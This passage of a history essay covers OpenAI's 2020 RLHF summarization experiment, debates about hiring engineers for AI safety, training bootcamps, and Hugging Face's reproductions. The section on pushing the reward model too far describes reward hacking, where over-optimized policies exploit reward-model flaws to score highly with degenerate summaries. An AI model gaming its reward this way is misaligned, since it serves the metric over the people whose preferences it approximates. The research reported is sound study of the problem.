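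In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the post announcing the work, OpenAI acknowledged that not all researchers had access to such computing. It also argued that the method saved money overall, because a small model trained on human feedback could beat a much larger one trained without it. That argument is reasonable for an organization that wants good summaries, but it is less helpful to a university group that wants to study the method on a model of 6.7 billion parameters.

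### A mismatch in precision

Storing weights in 16 bits instead of 32 saves memory but makes them less precise. The team found that reinforcement learning worked better with 32-bit weights, so they used them for all their policy runs, which doubled the memory needed for weights.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" does not explain why precision mattered, but rounding is a likely cause. Adam typically changes a weight by about the learning rate in each update, and the learning rate for the larger policy started at 0.000007. Near 0.1, neighboring 16-bit numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so a 16-bit weight of 0.1 would round back to its old value every time unless the software compensated. Neighboring 32-bit numbers there are less than a hundred-millionth apart, so the change registers. Supervised training of the same model used a learning rate four times as high, which would make it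 less sensitive to rounding.

The team had, however, trained the supervised models for Reddit summaries with 16-bit weights, and these models would have done slightly better with 32-bit weights. They were the baselines for judging the value of human feedback, so the mismatch slightly favored the team's own method. Stiennon and colleagues admitted in a footnote that they "forgot to address this" before the human evaluations. They estimated that it mattered less than making the model 20 percent larger. The main comparison was with a model ten times larger, so the mismatch can't account for the result. Still, it shows how a setting chosen for one part of a system can distort a measurement in another without causing a visible failure.

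### Labeling as a system to build

The 2019 experiment had produced models that labelers liked but researchers didn't. To prevent this, Stiennon and colleagues started by comparing many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers and discussed disagreements with them before writing instructions for a larger group. OpenAI eventually hired about 80 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labeling companies Scale and Lionbridge. It paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison, which reduced their incentive to hurry.

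The team built its own website for the labeling. New labelers began with paid training on a shared set of examples. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

For each comparison, the labeler first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. The labeler then read the post and marked a point on a 9-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was. The site also had space for explanations and for concerns about the question. Labelers in 2019 had no such space when they had to choose among obscene continuations. The site stored the answers in a central database.

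Monitoring continued throughout the project:

- Between 10 and 20 percent of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could measure agreement and show people where they had differed from others.
- Researchers sometimes did the task themselves and compared their answers with each labeler's.
- Most batches included comparisons between human summaries and those of a supervised model. If labelers' choices on these had shifted over time, the team would have known that their standards were drifting. The choices stayed about the same.
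- Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes have a video call with a researcher.

This work took thousands of hours of labelers' time. Even 2,000 hours would average nearly two minutes for each of the 64,832 comparisons, while labelers in 2017 judged a pair of video clips in three to five seconds. At the US minimum wage, which the 2017 team used for its estimate, 2,000 hours would cost $14,500. The actual labeling cost was presumably higher, and the researchers' time was an additional expense.

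Because of this effort, labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another. On comparisons between two summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time (plus or minus 2 points), and researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time (plus or minus 4 points). Guessing would give 50 percent. In 2019, the researchers had agreed with one another about Reddit summaries clearly more often than they agreed with the labelers.

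Across the whole training set, agreement between labelers and researchers was lower, at an estimated 73 percent, and ranged from about 65 to 85 percent depending on the labeler and the difficulty of the comparison. Some of the disagreement came from the task itself. Researchers reached about 95 percent agreement only on comparisons they had discussed with each other. In one example from the paper, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary covers the general situation but wrongly describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

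The team usually collected one label per comparison so that it could label more comparisons. Taking the majority answer of three labelers would have raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent, but it would have tripled the number of labels needed. Removing uncertain answers or weak labelers from the data generally made the reward model worse. Label quality therefore depended mostly on training and supervising the labelers before and during the work. For an engineer, that means ordinary software development that involves no reinforcement learning, such as building a website, a database and a monitoring system.

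### Better summaries, with some reservations

Labelers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. The rate was 43 percent for a supervised model about ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries. It was about 70 percent for the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback. On a 7-point scale, labelers gave that model's summaries a perfect overall score 45 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the human summaries and 20 percent for a supervised model of the same size.

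Length accounted for some of this. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, which can cover more of the post, and the models learned to write up to the 48-token limit. To correct for length, the team fitted a statistical model that predicted labelers' choices from the source of each summary and the ratio of the two lengths. With lengths equal, the larger model's score fell from about 70 to about 65 percent, still a clear win. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

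The models also copied less than the 2019 models, though the two papers measured copying differently. Stiennon and colleagues checked how many pairs of neighboring words in a summary also appeared, in the same order, in the post. About 46 percent of the larger model's pairs did, slightly fewer than the supervised model's 49 percent.

News articles were a harder test because neither the supervised fine-tuning nor the labels had included any. The larger model's summaries scored 5.25 out of 7. A model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries scored slightly higher, at 5.40, with summaries almost twice as long. The human summaries scored 5.54, and the first three sentences of the article scored highest, at 6.23.

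In 2019 OpenAI had blamed a similar preference on labelers taking shortcuts. This time the researchers examined 20 of the 143 cases in which labelers had rated an article's first three sentences at least 3 points above the human summary, and found the judgments reasonable. In 13 of the 20, the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that was not in the article. The likely reason is that these summaries were highlights from the news sites, written for people who had already seen the headline. The labelers of 2019 may have taken shortcuts too, but the benchmark's human summaries were part of the problem.

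A larger reservation is that the supervised models learned from Reddit users' own summaries, which are of uneven quality. To compare comparisons with demonstrations fairly, the team would have had to pay people to spend the same thousands of hours writing good summaries, then train a model on those. They did not do this because of the expense. The 61 and 43 percent results therefore show that training on careful comparisons beat imitating Reddit users' summaries, but not whether it would beat imitating careful demonstrations. OpenAI also conceded that the models had probably not reached human level, since the human summaries were not the best that people can write.

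The team trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percent, and doubling the parameters raised it by about 1.8 percent. At those rates, going from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters improves accuracy as much as collecting about 15 times as many comparisons. The team could therefore use more computing in place of some labeling, which gave them a reason to take on the infrastructure problems of larger models.

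### Pushing the reward model too far

Even a good reward model only approximates the preferences of the people it learned from. To test how far they could trust theirs, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of it, with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. Further optimization kept raising the predicted reward, but labelers liked the summaries less. Eventually, summaries with higher predicted rewards tended to be worse. The best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the top 1 percent of human summaries.

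The worst summaries are easy to recognize because most of them complain about something "stubbornly" postponed or continued and end with a plea for help. For a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, the over-optimized policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The policy used almost the same formula for a landlord who had not fixed a refrigerator and for an employee who watched Netflix all day. These summaries still contain the rough gist of each post, which presumably helped them score well.

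This policy had drifted 250 nats from the supervised model, compared with 14 for the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy. Over a 48-token summary, a drift of 14 nats makes each token on average about 1.3 times as likely as it was under the supervised model, and 250 nats makes it about 180 times as likely. In three runs of the smaller model against the same reward model, halving the penalty coefficient β from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the drift fivefold, from 3.8 to 19 nats.

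The team tested its reward models on summaries altered by hand and found some flaws that a policy could exploit. The models were good at detecting reversed roles, such as who left whom, and the larger one picked the correct version 97 percent of the time. But when people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model preferred the improved version only 63 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for human judges. The team also added the pointless question "What should I do?" to the end of summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories. The smaller model preferred the version with the question about two times in three, probably because so many of the posts it had learned from were requests for relationship advice. The larger model usually preferred the original.

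Over-optimization also occurred when the team selected summaries by ROUGE score instead of by a learned reward, and quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level. In practice, the reward curve is the easiest thing to watch during training, but it keeps rising after the summaries have started to get worse. The team could find the turning point only by training several policies, each optimized against the reward to a different degree, and paying people to compare their summaries.

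### Who did the work

Stiennon and colleagues described the project as a joint effort of OpenAI's Reflection team, led by Christiano. Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang, Jeffrey Wu and Daniel Ziegler were listed first, in random order, and Ryan Lowe and Chelsea Voss contributed full time for most of the project. Including Christiano, that makes seven people, compared with two on OpenAI's safety team in mid-2017. The other two authors were Amodei and Alec Radford.

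The acknowledgments credit Ben Mann, Tom Brown, Nick Ryder and Melanie Subbiah with training and evaluating the pretrained models. Six people and "many others" improved the computing infrastructure, and Scott Gray wrote fast GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out the basic calculations on a graphics card. Beth Barnes helped hire labelers. The team also thanked 36 contractors by name for the labels.

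Most of the infrastructure staff held engineering jobs. In a press statement for the NeurIPS conference, OpenAI described Eric Sigler and Mateusz Litwin as software engineers working on supercomputing infrastructure, Benjamin Chess as the engineering manager for supercomputing, Christopher Berner as head of compute, and Gray as a research engineer. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on GPT-3, describes a participant who thought this was typical of such large models and compared the work to experiments at particle accelerators, which need many people with different skills.

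The credits don't prove that safety research at this scale needs a large engineering staff. They record who helped, but not for how long or whether the project would have failed without them. They also don't separate engineering from research among the authors. Ziegler had joined OpenAI as a research engineer, and by 2020 he was one of four joint first authors, listed in random order.

The infrastructure staff had done the same work for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues credit all six with optimizing OpenAI's clusters for its largest models, and Gray with the GPU kernels used in training. OpenAI would have employed these people whether or not it had a safety team. The credits are equally consistent with the view that experiments on large models need such engineers and the view that a safety team of seven can manage without hiring any if its company already employs them. A group outside such a company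 would have had to find its own engineers or use smaller models. OpenAI released the comparisons and code for running the 1.3-billion-parameter models, but the public rebuilding of the training system came later.

Job advertisements are better evidence of need, because employers have to pay the people they hire. OpenAI's announcement of the results ended with "we're hiring!", and around October 2020 Christiano advertised for machine-learning engineers and researchers in a forum post, *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*. The work included writing code for training experiments on large language models, finding out why models were learning badly, and maintaining the software that passed tasks to about 70 labelers. Most pieces of the team's code had one to three maintainers and two to four users.

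When a reader asked how to reach the level OpenAI expected, another commenter linked to the 2018 interview with Olsson and Ziegler. A strong engineer without a machine-learning background could apply, though Christiano made no promises about how well the team would handle such applications. He planned to add only one or two people to the team of seven over the following months, and said it was short of both excellent researchers and excellent engineers.

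## 2021–2022: Safety organizations recruit engineers

In November 2021, about a year after Christiano's advertisement, Andy Jones made a much broader appeal in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (Jones, 2021). Jones was an engineer at Anthropic, an AI company that Amodei, Brown and other former OpenAI staff had founded earlier that year. He wrote that a shortage of great engineers was limiting Anthropic's safety work, and that several other safety organizations had told him they felt the same. Anthropic also wanted more researchers and operations staff, but he said the shortage was specifically in engineering.

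### An argument from GPT-3

Jones's explanation starts with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020. He thought it might already have some of the problems that more powerful systems would have, and that solving them in GPT-3 might help solve them later, though he didn't claim that GPT-3 was itself the kind of threat many safety researchers feared. People could now run experiments instead of only predicting what might go wrong, so AI safety had "suddenly developed an empirical subfield".

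Jones put the software for such a project at hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code. OpenAI's public version of the 2017 preference-learning system had under 1,000, not counting the agents. Jones's figures probably include general training software that a company would write for its models anyway, so they don't measure what safety research alone requires. He added that until the previous 18 months, few people in AI safety had invested in the skills to handle such projects, and that this was hurting Anthropic's recruitment.

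He did not mention learning from human comparisons or any of the three experiments OpenAI had built on it, so "suddenly" is a little unfair to the earlier work. OpenAI's safety team had been experimenting on trained models since 2017, and in 2018 Olsson and Ziegler had told programmers that some safety questions were concrete enough to test.

Two engineers, Tom Brown and Ben Mann, connect the experiments to Jones's appeal. As evidence that engineers could lead research, Jones pointed out that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors, Brown and Mann, were both engineers. They had also helped with OpenAI's preference-learning work, but Jones gave only GPT-3 as the reason for needing more engineers.

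### The pull-request test

Jones told readers to apply right away if, with a few weeks' work, they could write a substantial pull request for a major machine-learning library. A pull request is a proposed change, in this case a new feature or a fix for a serious bug, that the library's maintainers review before accepting. His example was PyTorch, an open-source library for building and training neural networks.

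Jones chose the test because it was close to the work he and his colleagues did every day. His *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic* (2021), an email he sent to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list six days later, went further and claimed that "all our research reduces to" this kind of work. That can't be literally true, since someone has to decide which experiments to run, but it suggests that they spent most of their hours on it.

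Anthropic's engineers needed only two qualities. All had been great software engineers before moving into AI safety, and all were easy to get on with. Many also had experience with distributed systems (programs spread over many machines) or numerical systems (programs that do large calculations quickly and accurately). Others could read current machine-learning papers comfortably, had thought a lot about AI safety, or knew a specialty such as security or data. Several had one or none of these extra strengths.

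The preference for distributed and numerical systems fits the 2020 summarization project. Splitting networks over several graphics cards was a distributed-systems problem, and choosing between 16-bit and 32-bit weights was a numerical one. A programmer could have learned to handle both without training a neural network.

When a developer with almost no knowledge of machine learning asked how far he was from being hired, Jones estimated that someone who already knew multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability would need a few months of full-time study before a lack of machine learning knowledge stopped being the obstacle. In 2018, Olsson had also suggested a few months. Jones expected people without the mathematics to need longer, but found it harder to predict how long.

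Jones had planned a second post on how to reach the standard, but found it much harder to write than he expected. In the meantime he recommended a guide from 80,000 Hours. A reader with more than five years' experience complained that it seemed to be for people who had never worked in software, and a commenter from 80,000 Hours then pointed experienced programmers to another guide, which came with an interview. That guide was apparently Olsson's from 2018, so the most detailed advice for a working programmer was three years old.

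### Engineers and researchers at one company

Anthropic made no hard distinction between engineers and researchers, and Jones thought the boundary was dissolving at every industrial laboratory he knew. He contrasted this with an older arrangement in which researchers wrote a prototype and handed it to engineers to clean up. He thought this picture put many good engineers off engineering jobs, so they applied for research jobs, where employers judged them on their weaker skills and they did worse than they should have.

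In his view, the old arrangement no longer worked because even the prototype now needed serious engineering. A small program with a few loops, which one researcher could write alone, didn't get as far as it once had. At Anthropic, he said, some of the purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves and trying variations in network design. One of the purest researchers had spent a week rewriting a protocol that lets programs on different machines call one another. The new hire who had excited his colleagues most was an engineer who built computing clusters for academics as a hobby.

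Ziegler's move from engineer to joint first author at OpenAI supports Jones's account, but the 2017 experiment needed neither a large program nor a computing cluster. Jones was describing research on the largest models at a well-funded company, so his account applies less to safety research in general.

### Too many applicants and too few engineers

Jones posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good, and many of its members went into AI safety. Readers on the two sites liked the clear test more than the hiring it described, but several objected to the test. One pointed out that people can't judge whether they could improve a library until they know its weaknesses, which takes long experience with it. This reader suggested that safety engineers publish a difficult practice problem or two instead.

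Another thought that "great" was too vague, and that a programmer could be great without being able to improve a machine-learning library at short notice. Jones replied that he had made the description "intentionally over-broad", and that he and other engineers in AI safety had tried hard to define great engineering but had missed the point because much of the skill was tacit. His answer was honest but gave rejected applicants little idea of what to improve.

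The sharpest criticism was of the second half of the test, which asked people for their thoughts on AI and the future. A commenter warned that this rewards people who speak well, which has little to do with the job. The commenter argued that technology companies with better hiring systems already turn away candidates who talk well but program badly, so those candidates would be overrepresented among Anthropic's applicants, and that publishing the question would let people rehearse. Jones replied that the question was meant for readers to ask themselves, and that Anthropic did not use it in hiring.

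Some of the engineers Anthropic wanted could not take the job. One reader could not move to where the jobs were, one lived in Ukraine, and one could only work part-time because of a child at home. Jones first said that Anthropic required in-person work, and later that it expected people to spend at least a quarter of each month in San Francisco. He conceded that this "certainly loses us some talent" but thought the benefit to the company's culture justified it.

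Others had applied and failed. One had been rejected by Anthropic for a research job five minutes before commenting. A self-taught web programmer said they had spent four years trying to get into the field. They said people in AI safety kept calling the problem an emergency while implying that only the top 1 percent of programmers who lived near San Francisco could help. As evidence, they noted that a bootcamp run by Redwood Research, a safety organization in Berkeley, had just received about 500 applications for 30 places.

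Another reader asked why there was a shortage when most people at effective-altruism meetups in Boston and the San Francisco area seemed to be software engineers. Jones answered that many didn't know safety organizations wanted them, and that many lacked the right experience, which he said was in numerical and distributed systems more than machine learning. He also said Anthropic was looking for "very, very good" engineers.

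The last reason best explains how Anthropic could have a shortage despite so many applications. It was short of people who passed a very high bar, would move to San Francisco and cared about AI safety, and hundreds of applicants below the bar did not help. Much of the shortage was the company's choice, since remote work or more training on the job would have enlarged the supply, though it would have burdened existing staff somewhat. One reader asked why the engineers had to be committed to safety, since Anthropic would surely attract talented people who weren't. Another asked whether Anthropic would want a great engineer who was skeptical about the alignment problem, and the answer was yes, though that engineer might not want to work there.

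Readers also questioned Jones's list of employers. Along with Anthropic, Redwood and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, he originally recommended Cohere, which builds large language models. One reader could find nothing about extreme risks on Cohere's website and suspected the company might be increasing them. A Cohere employee replied that its safety team was growing fast and needed the same kind of engineers, mainly to make its existing models as safe as possible. The list now has Apollo, a safety organization, in place of Cohere. Much of the engineer shortage that Jones described in AI safety evidently existed at any company that trained large models.

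### The case for researchers

In 2022 Richard Ngo compiled the curriculum for AGI Safety Fundamentals, an eight-week reading program on alignment. It suggested that people with extensive experience of reinforcement learning try to replicate the 2017 preference experiment in a simpler setting, as the "harder" of two projects. The course ended with a session on careers. The careers handout included Jones's post, but it began with an excerpt by someone who had heard a different view from people at the laboratories.

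The excerpt came from *Careers in Beneficial AI Research* (Gleave, 2020). Adam Gleave, a PhD student at Berkeley who had interviewed prospective research engineers, wrote that progress needed both experienced researchers and research engineers, but that most of the industry groups he had spoken to slightly preferred more researchers. The document is dated July 2020, two months after GPT-3 came out, but it recommends Anthropic and Redwood, which did not exist then, so the text must have changed later.

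Gleave and Jones both relied on private conversations, and neither said how many groups he had asked. They may have been describing different times, since Jones thought the need for engineers had grown in the 18 months before he wrote. They agreed on the value of great engineers. Gleave said groups would rather hire a great research engineer than an average researcher, and Jones wanted only great engineers.

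They were also talking about different skills. Gleave divided technical work into four kinds: general software engineering, turning a research idea into a working model, choosing research directions, and theory. Research engineers needed a lot of skill at implementing models and some general software engineering, though Jones put more weight on the latter. Gleave thought strong software engineers could usually learn to implement models, but that it took time, and he cited Matthew Rahtz's eight-month reproduction of the 2017 experiment as representative. By the time of the 2022 handout, Rahtz was an engineer at DeepMind. Research judgment and theory took much longer to learn and required experienced mentors, which is a good reason for a group to focus more on finding researchers even when it lacks engineers too.

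### Training the engineers

Redwood Research also trained engineers. In January 2022, it ran the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) with Lightcone for 28 people. Redwood had planned for 20 places and expanded to 30, but still accepted only about 6 percent of applicants. It wanted strong programmers who knew about a year of university-level applied mathematics. Participants worked in pairs for about eight hours a day, in addition to lectures and reading.

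| Period | Main work |
|---|---|
| Before the start | Practice with calculations on arrays of numbers in PyTorch |
| Week 1 | Rebuild an image-recognition network and part of PyTorch itself |
| Week 2 | Rebuild the language models BERT and GPT-2, and fine-tune them |
| Week 3 | Split large networks over several processors; reinforcement learning, including on language models |
| Week 4 (optional) | Individual projects, and sessions with alignment researchers |

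The third week covered two of the main technical difficulties of the 2020 experiment. The main curriculum contained little about alignment, which surprised some participants. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood explained that alignment research on real models needs basically the same skills as other work on those models, so people could learn the skills first and apply them to alignment later.

Shlegeris also rejected the usual approach of reproducing a whole paper, which Olsson and Gleave had both recommended. He had participants build many small pieces in a careful order, because they learned much faster when they could quickly see whether something worked. Rahtz's experience with slow debugging supports this, and a course can be designed so that most mistakes show up within minutes.

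Redwood hired three of the participants and three of the teaching assistants. It made an offer to a fourth participant, who chose a job outside alignment. About two thirds of the participants were students who could not start work immediately, which left nine or ten who could. If all four offers went to people in that group, Redwood wanted to hire nearly half of them. That rate is impressive, but Redwood had picked the 28 participants from a pool of 500, and some of them would probably have found similar jobs anyway.

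For a second round, starting in August 2022, Redwood planned about 40 places and paid for travel, housing and food. An Oxford group advertised a two-week version for about 10 people that September. A later program, ARENA, took its curriculum partly from MLAB and gave participants at least 240 hours to build their skills. The AGI Safety Fundamentals course taught ideas rather than programming, and its organizers tracked participants' careers. *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024) reports that the share of participants working on AI safety rose from 5 to 37 percent. People who sign up for such a course often already want to enter the field, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the course.

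Among the larger laboratories, OpenAI offered a six-month residency and DeepMind took student interns. In 2022, someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether safety laboratories would hire self-taught machine-learning engineers, and was told that Redwood, Anthropic and OpenAI's safety team had all done so.

### How the career advice changed

80,000 Hours moved toward Jones's position over two years. On the day Jones published his appeal, the organization's co-founder posted its existing guidance, *AI Safety researcher career review* (Todd, 2021), to the same forum. The review divided technical safety jobs into research and engineering. Researchers directed the work, and engineers built the systems and did the analysis. It described engineering as a good alternative for people who did not want to be research scientists.

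Todd usually recommended starting with a PhD in machine learning at a good school, because academic centers and DeepMind were likely to require one for research jobs. Engineers could do a master's degree or train in industry instead. But none of the three people whose careers he used as examples had a PhD. They were Ziegler, Olsson, who was by then at Anthropic, and Chris Olah, who had no university degree. A reader commented that the advice on PhDs might be out of date, citing an 80,000 Hours interview with Jan Leike, who had strongly recommended a PhD in 2018.

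The organization's February 2022 review of software engineering as a career linked to Jones's post. In July 2023 it published a new review of safety research, *AI safety technical research career review*, which tells strong software engineers that they could apply immediately for empirical research jobs, even without a background in machine learning. The main division had shifted from researchers and engineers to research leads, who propose projects and set direction, and contributors, who carry them out and need to be very good at programming.

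The new review included DeepMind's hiring test, about reproducing a typical paper, and Jones's test in slightly more demanding wording. It changed his "new feature" to a complex new feature and his serious bug to a very serious one. Readers who might have passed the original test could have ruled themselves out.

80,000 Hours still thought that lead roles probably had more impact than contributor roles, and that a PhD was the normal way to become a lead. But it told readers that most jobs did not require a PhD, that contributors could become leads, and that the boundary between the two was blurring at some large laboratories. It again pointed them to its interview with two machine-learning engineers who had succeeded without finishing a PhD. It recommended Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as places to learn the work, but warned that a job at a leading laboratory carried some risk of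 doing harm.

The new review also gave a shortage of managers as a reason why jobs remained hard to get despite the need for engineers. A new engineer needs someone to choose the project and check the results, so an organization can be short of engineers and still unable to absorb many of them. Gleave had reported the same problem from the organizations' side, as a need for researchers.

80,000 Hours' list of approaches for new researchers included learning from human feedback, but also interpretability (working out what happens inside a network), tests for dangerous abilities, and making models robust to unfamiliar inputs. All of these need people who can run experiments on trained models, so by 2023 the case for recruiting engineers no longer depended on preference learning, if it ever had.

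### Product builders

In November 2022, Ought, which had advertised for research engineers in 2018, argued that Jones's appeal was too narrow. *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* addressed web developers, designers, product managers and founders. Ought reasoned that researchers now had concrete ideas for building safer AI, and that someone had to turn them into systems people used.

Most of its examples involved factored cognition, which means breaking a hard question into small steps that people can check. This is closely related to the amplification method that Ziegler had worked on at OpenAI. Ought had released software that records each step and displays the whole process. The displays could be huge and oddly shaped, so making them readable called for an interface designer. Ought also wanted software that recorded every request it sent to a language model. After perhaps 1,000 or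 100,000 examples, it could train a new model to replace the slow step-by-step process.

Product managers would decide how much reasoning to show in Elicit, Ought's research assistant. Short answers save users time, but seeing the reasoning gives them grounds to trust the answers. Ought called interface design an alignment problem.

Companies with no interest in safety face many of the same choices, and the benefit for safety depends on whether factored cognition works for the problems that matter. Still, the labeling website that OpenAI built for the 2020 experiment gives the argument some support, because the experiment depended on the site, and building it took ordinary product development.

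### From experiment to product

Meanwhile, RLHF had become part of a commercial product. In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, the default model for its API customers. Four of the nine people who wrote the 2020 summarization paper worked on InstructGPT, which used much the same method. About 40 contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked answers the models produced. Most of the prompts came from people using OpenAI's models, whereas the earlier project had used Reddit posts.

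Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They also preferred models trained with reinforcement learning to models that only imitated the contractors' answers. The 2020 team could not afford to make that comparison with paid demonstrations. OpenAI made it, but did not spend equal hours on each kind of data. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3 originally, so a company that already owned a large model could make it much more useful with little additional computing.

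Anthropic published its own version in April 2022. People chatted with an assistant and picked the better of two replies, and the team updated the reward model and the policy about once a week. This was close to the batched labeling that Ziegler and colleagues had recommended. Jones was the paper's second author, and Olsson, Brown and Amodei were also authors. Less than five months earlier, Jones had left preference learning out of his appeal for engineers.

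Some people in the field worried that this success also sped up AI development as a whole. Gleave had similarly warned that infrastructure engineers speed up everything a company does, whether or not it is strongly committed to safety. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained by nearly the same method and released that November, made the method's commercial value clear. An engineer who could run a labeling operation and keep PPO stable on a large model was now useful to any company that wanted a chatbot, including those with no safety team.

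## From 2023: The training systems are rebuilt as public software

After ChatGPT, many researchers outside the large laboratories wanted to train models the same way. OpenAI had not released the system it used to train ChatGPT, but it had published code and data from its 2019 and 2020 language experiments. Engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and maintains widely used software for running them, rebuilt those experiments. They chose the older work because short summaries are easier to judge than a chatbot's long answers, and training on short texts is faster.

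### Matching the 2019 code

In October 2023, Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra released a new version of the 2019 system. On the style tasks, its learning curves, which track the reward and other measurements during training, were nearly identical to those of OpenAI's code.

To compare the two, they first had to get OpenAI's four-year-old program to run. Part of its data was lost or corrupted, so they substituted similar data. The program ran out of memory on a single V100 graphics card and on eight V100s with 16 GB each. Its old version of TensorFlow did not work with newer A100 cards. It ran only on a machine with eight 32 GB V100s, which only Amazon rented out, for about $31 an hour.

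Their list of details shows how many small choices the new version had to copy, including how to handle padding. A graphics card processes several prompts at once, and they must all have the same length, so the program fills up the short ones with padding tokens. GPT-2 has no padding token. Programmers often use its end-of-text marker instead, but OpenAI's code had a separate token and skipped it when numbering positions. If one real token and two padding tokens come before the answer, the answer's first token gets position 1, not 3. Counting the padding would change the probabilities the model calculates for the same answer. Hugging Face's software already makes this correction when it generates text, and the output collapsed when the team also supplied the position numbers.

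Another detail was temperature, a setting that controls how predictable a model's word choices are. OpenAI's code applied the same temperature when calculating a text's probability as when generating the text. When the team left this out in an informal test, the policy drifted from the original model faster than expected and performed worse.

OpenAI's paper mentioned reward normalization, but not that the code applied it both before and after training the reward model. If a sample of scores averaged 3 with a standard deviation of 2, the code would multiply every score by 0.5 and subtract 1.5, giving an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without this step, a fixed KL penalty would have a stronger effect in a run with small scores than in one with large scores.

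The most surprising difference was in the Adam algorithm, which divides each update by a measure of recent gradients plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. TensorFlow and PyTorch add this constant at different points in the calculation. With the usual settings, PyTorch's constant is in effect about 30 times smaller at the first step, so early updates are larger. After two passes over identical data, Hugging Face found that the largest increase in any token's probability was 1.8-fold with PyTorch's Adam, compared with 1.2-fold in OpenAI's code, and that PPO limited changes 4.4 times as often. The smallest GPT-2 performed about the same either way, but in the largest one the drift spiked much higher with PyTorch's Adam. The team wrote their own TensorFlow-style Adam to match the original.

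A careful reader could not have learned about the Adam problem from OpenAI's paper, because the problem arises only when someone moves the program to another library. Most of the other details were in OpenAI's public code, but it was hard to tell which lines mattered.

The team did not reproduce the 2019 summaries. The reward rose, but the policy overfitted and did not become the "smart copier" that OpenAI had described. One run took almost four days, which would cost nearly $3,000, and the graphics cards were busy only about 30 percent of the time.

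### Reproducing the 2020 summaries

In March 2024, a larger team led by Huang reported that it had reproduced the 2020 summarization experiment. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* describes the work and lists 25 implementation details. It was the first open reproduction of OpenAI's finding that larger models trained with RLHF write better summaries. The team used Pythia, a family of public language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size from four random starting points, on machines with eight Nvidia H100 graphics cards.

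They departed from OpenAI's recipe in several ways:

| | OpenAI, 2020 | Hugging Face, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | OpenAI's own, designed like GPT-3 | Pythia |
| Learning rates | Searched for separately at each stage | 0.000003 at every stage |
| Longest summary | 48 tokens | 53 Pythia tokens, about the same length |
| Comparisons | Collected from about 80 contractors | OpenAI's released data |
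| Judge of the results | Paid labelers | GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model |

GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries over the human ones nearly 80 percent of the time. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models also beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's labelers had preferred its larger model's summaries roughly 70 percent of the time, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the judges differed. GPT-3.5 chose the models' longer summaries more often, but the models trained with PPO beat the supervised ones at every length.

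Even with OpenAI's paper, code and finished model, the team had to infer parts of the procedure, so its account is full of phrases such as "we suspect" and "an educated guess". For example, OpenAI trained the policy on a million episodes but had far fewer posts, so the team assumed that OpenAI had shuffled and reused the posts, going through them about eight and a half times in all.

The team also had to work out how OpenAI's model had learned to finish its summaries within the length limit. The reward model learns to score a summary only at its end marker, and its scores at earlier tokens are meaningless and almost always negative. A summary that reaches the limit before the marker therefore has no valid score. The team suspected that OpenAI gave such summaries a fixed score of −1, as it had done in 2019 with text that lacked a period. A fixed score keeps the reward well defined and teaches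 the policy to stop. The team also warned against using the end marker as padding. Supervised training ignores padding, so it would ignore the end markers too, and the model would not learn to stop.

Dropout, the technique that had caused one of Matthew Rahtz's bugs, also had to be turned off. With it on, a model gives the same text a slightly different probability each time, so neither the KL penalty nor PPO's limit on changes works reliably.

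The published failures are as useful as the details. With the same code and settings, two of the four smallest models drifted about 50 and 85 nats from where they started. They earned more total reward than the other two, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20 percent of the time. Some ran words together without spaces. An engineer who had trained only one small model could easily have misjudged whether the code worked.

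Some of the listed details may be unnecessary. When the team left out reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch and was part of the 2019 code, the summaries got longer and won more often, but at equal lengths there was little difference. Rahtz had also found that he could leave out several features of the 2017 system.

### Training without a reward model

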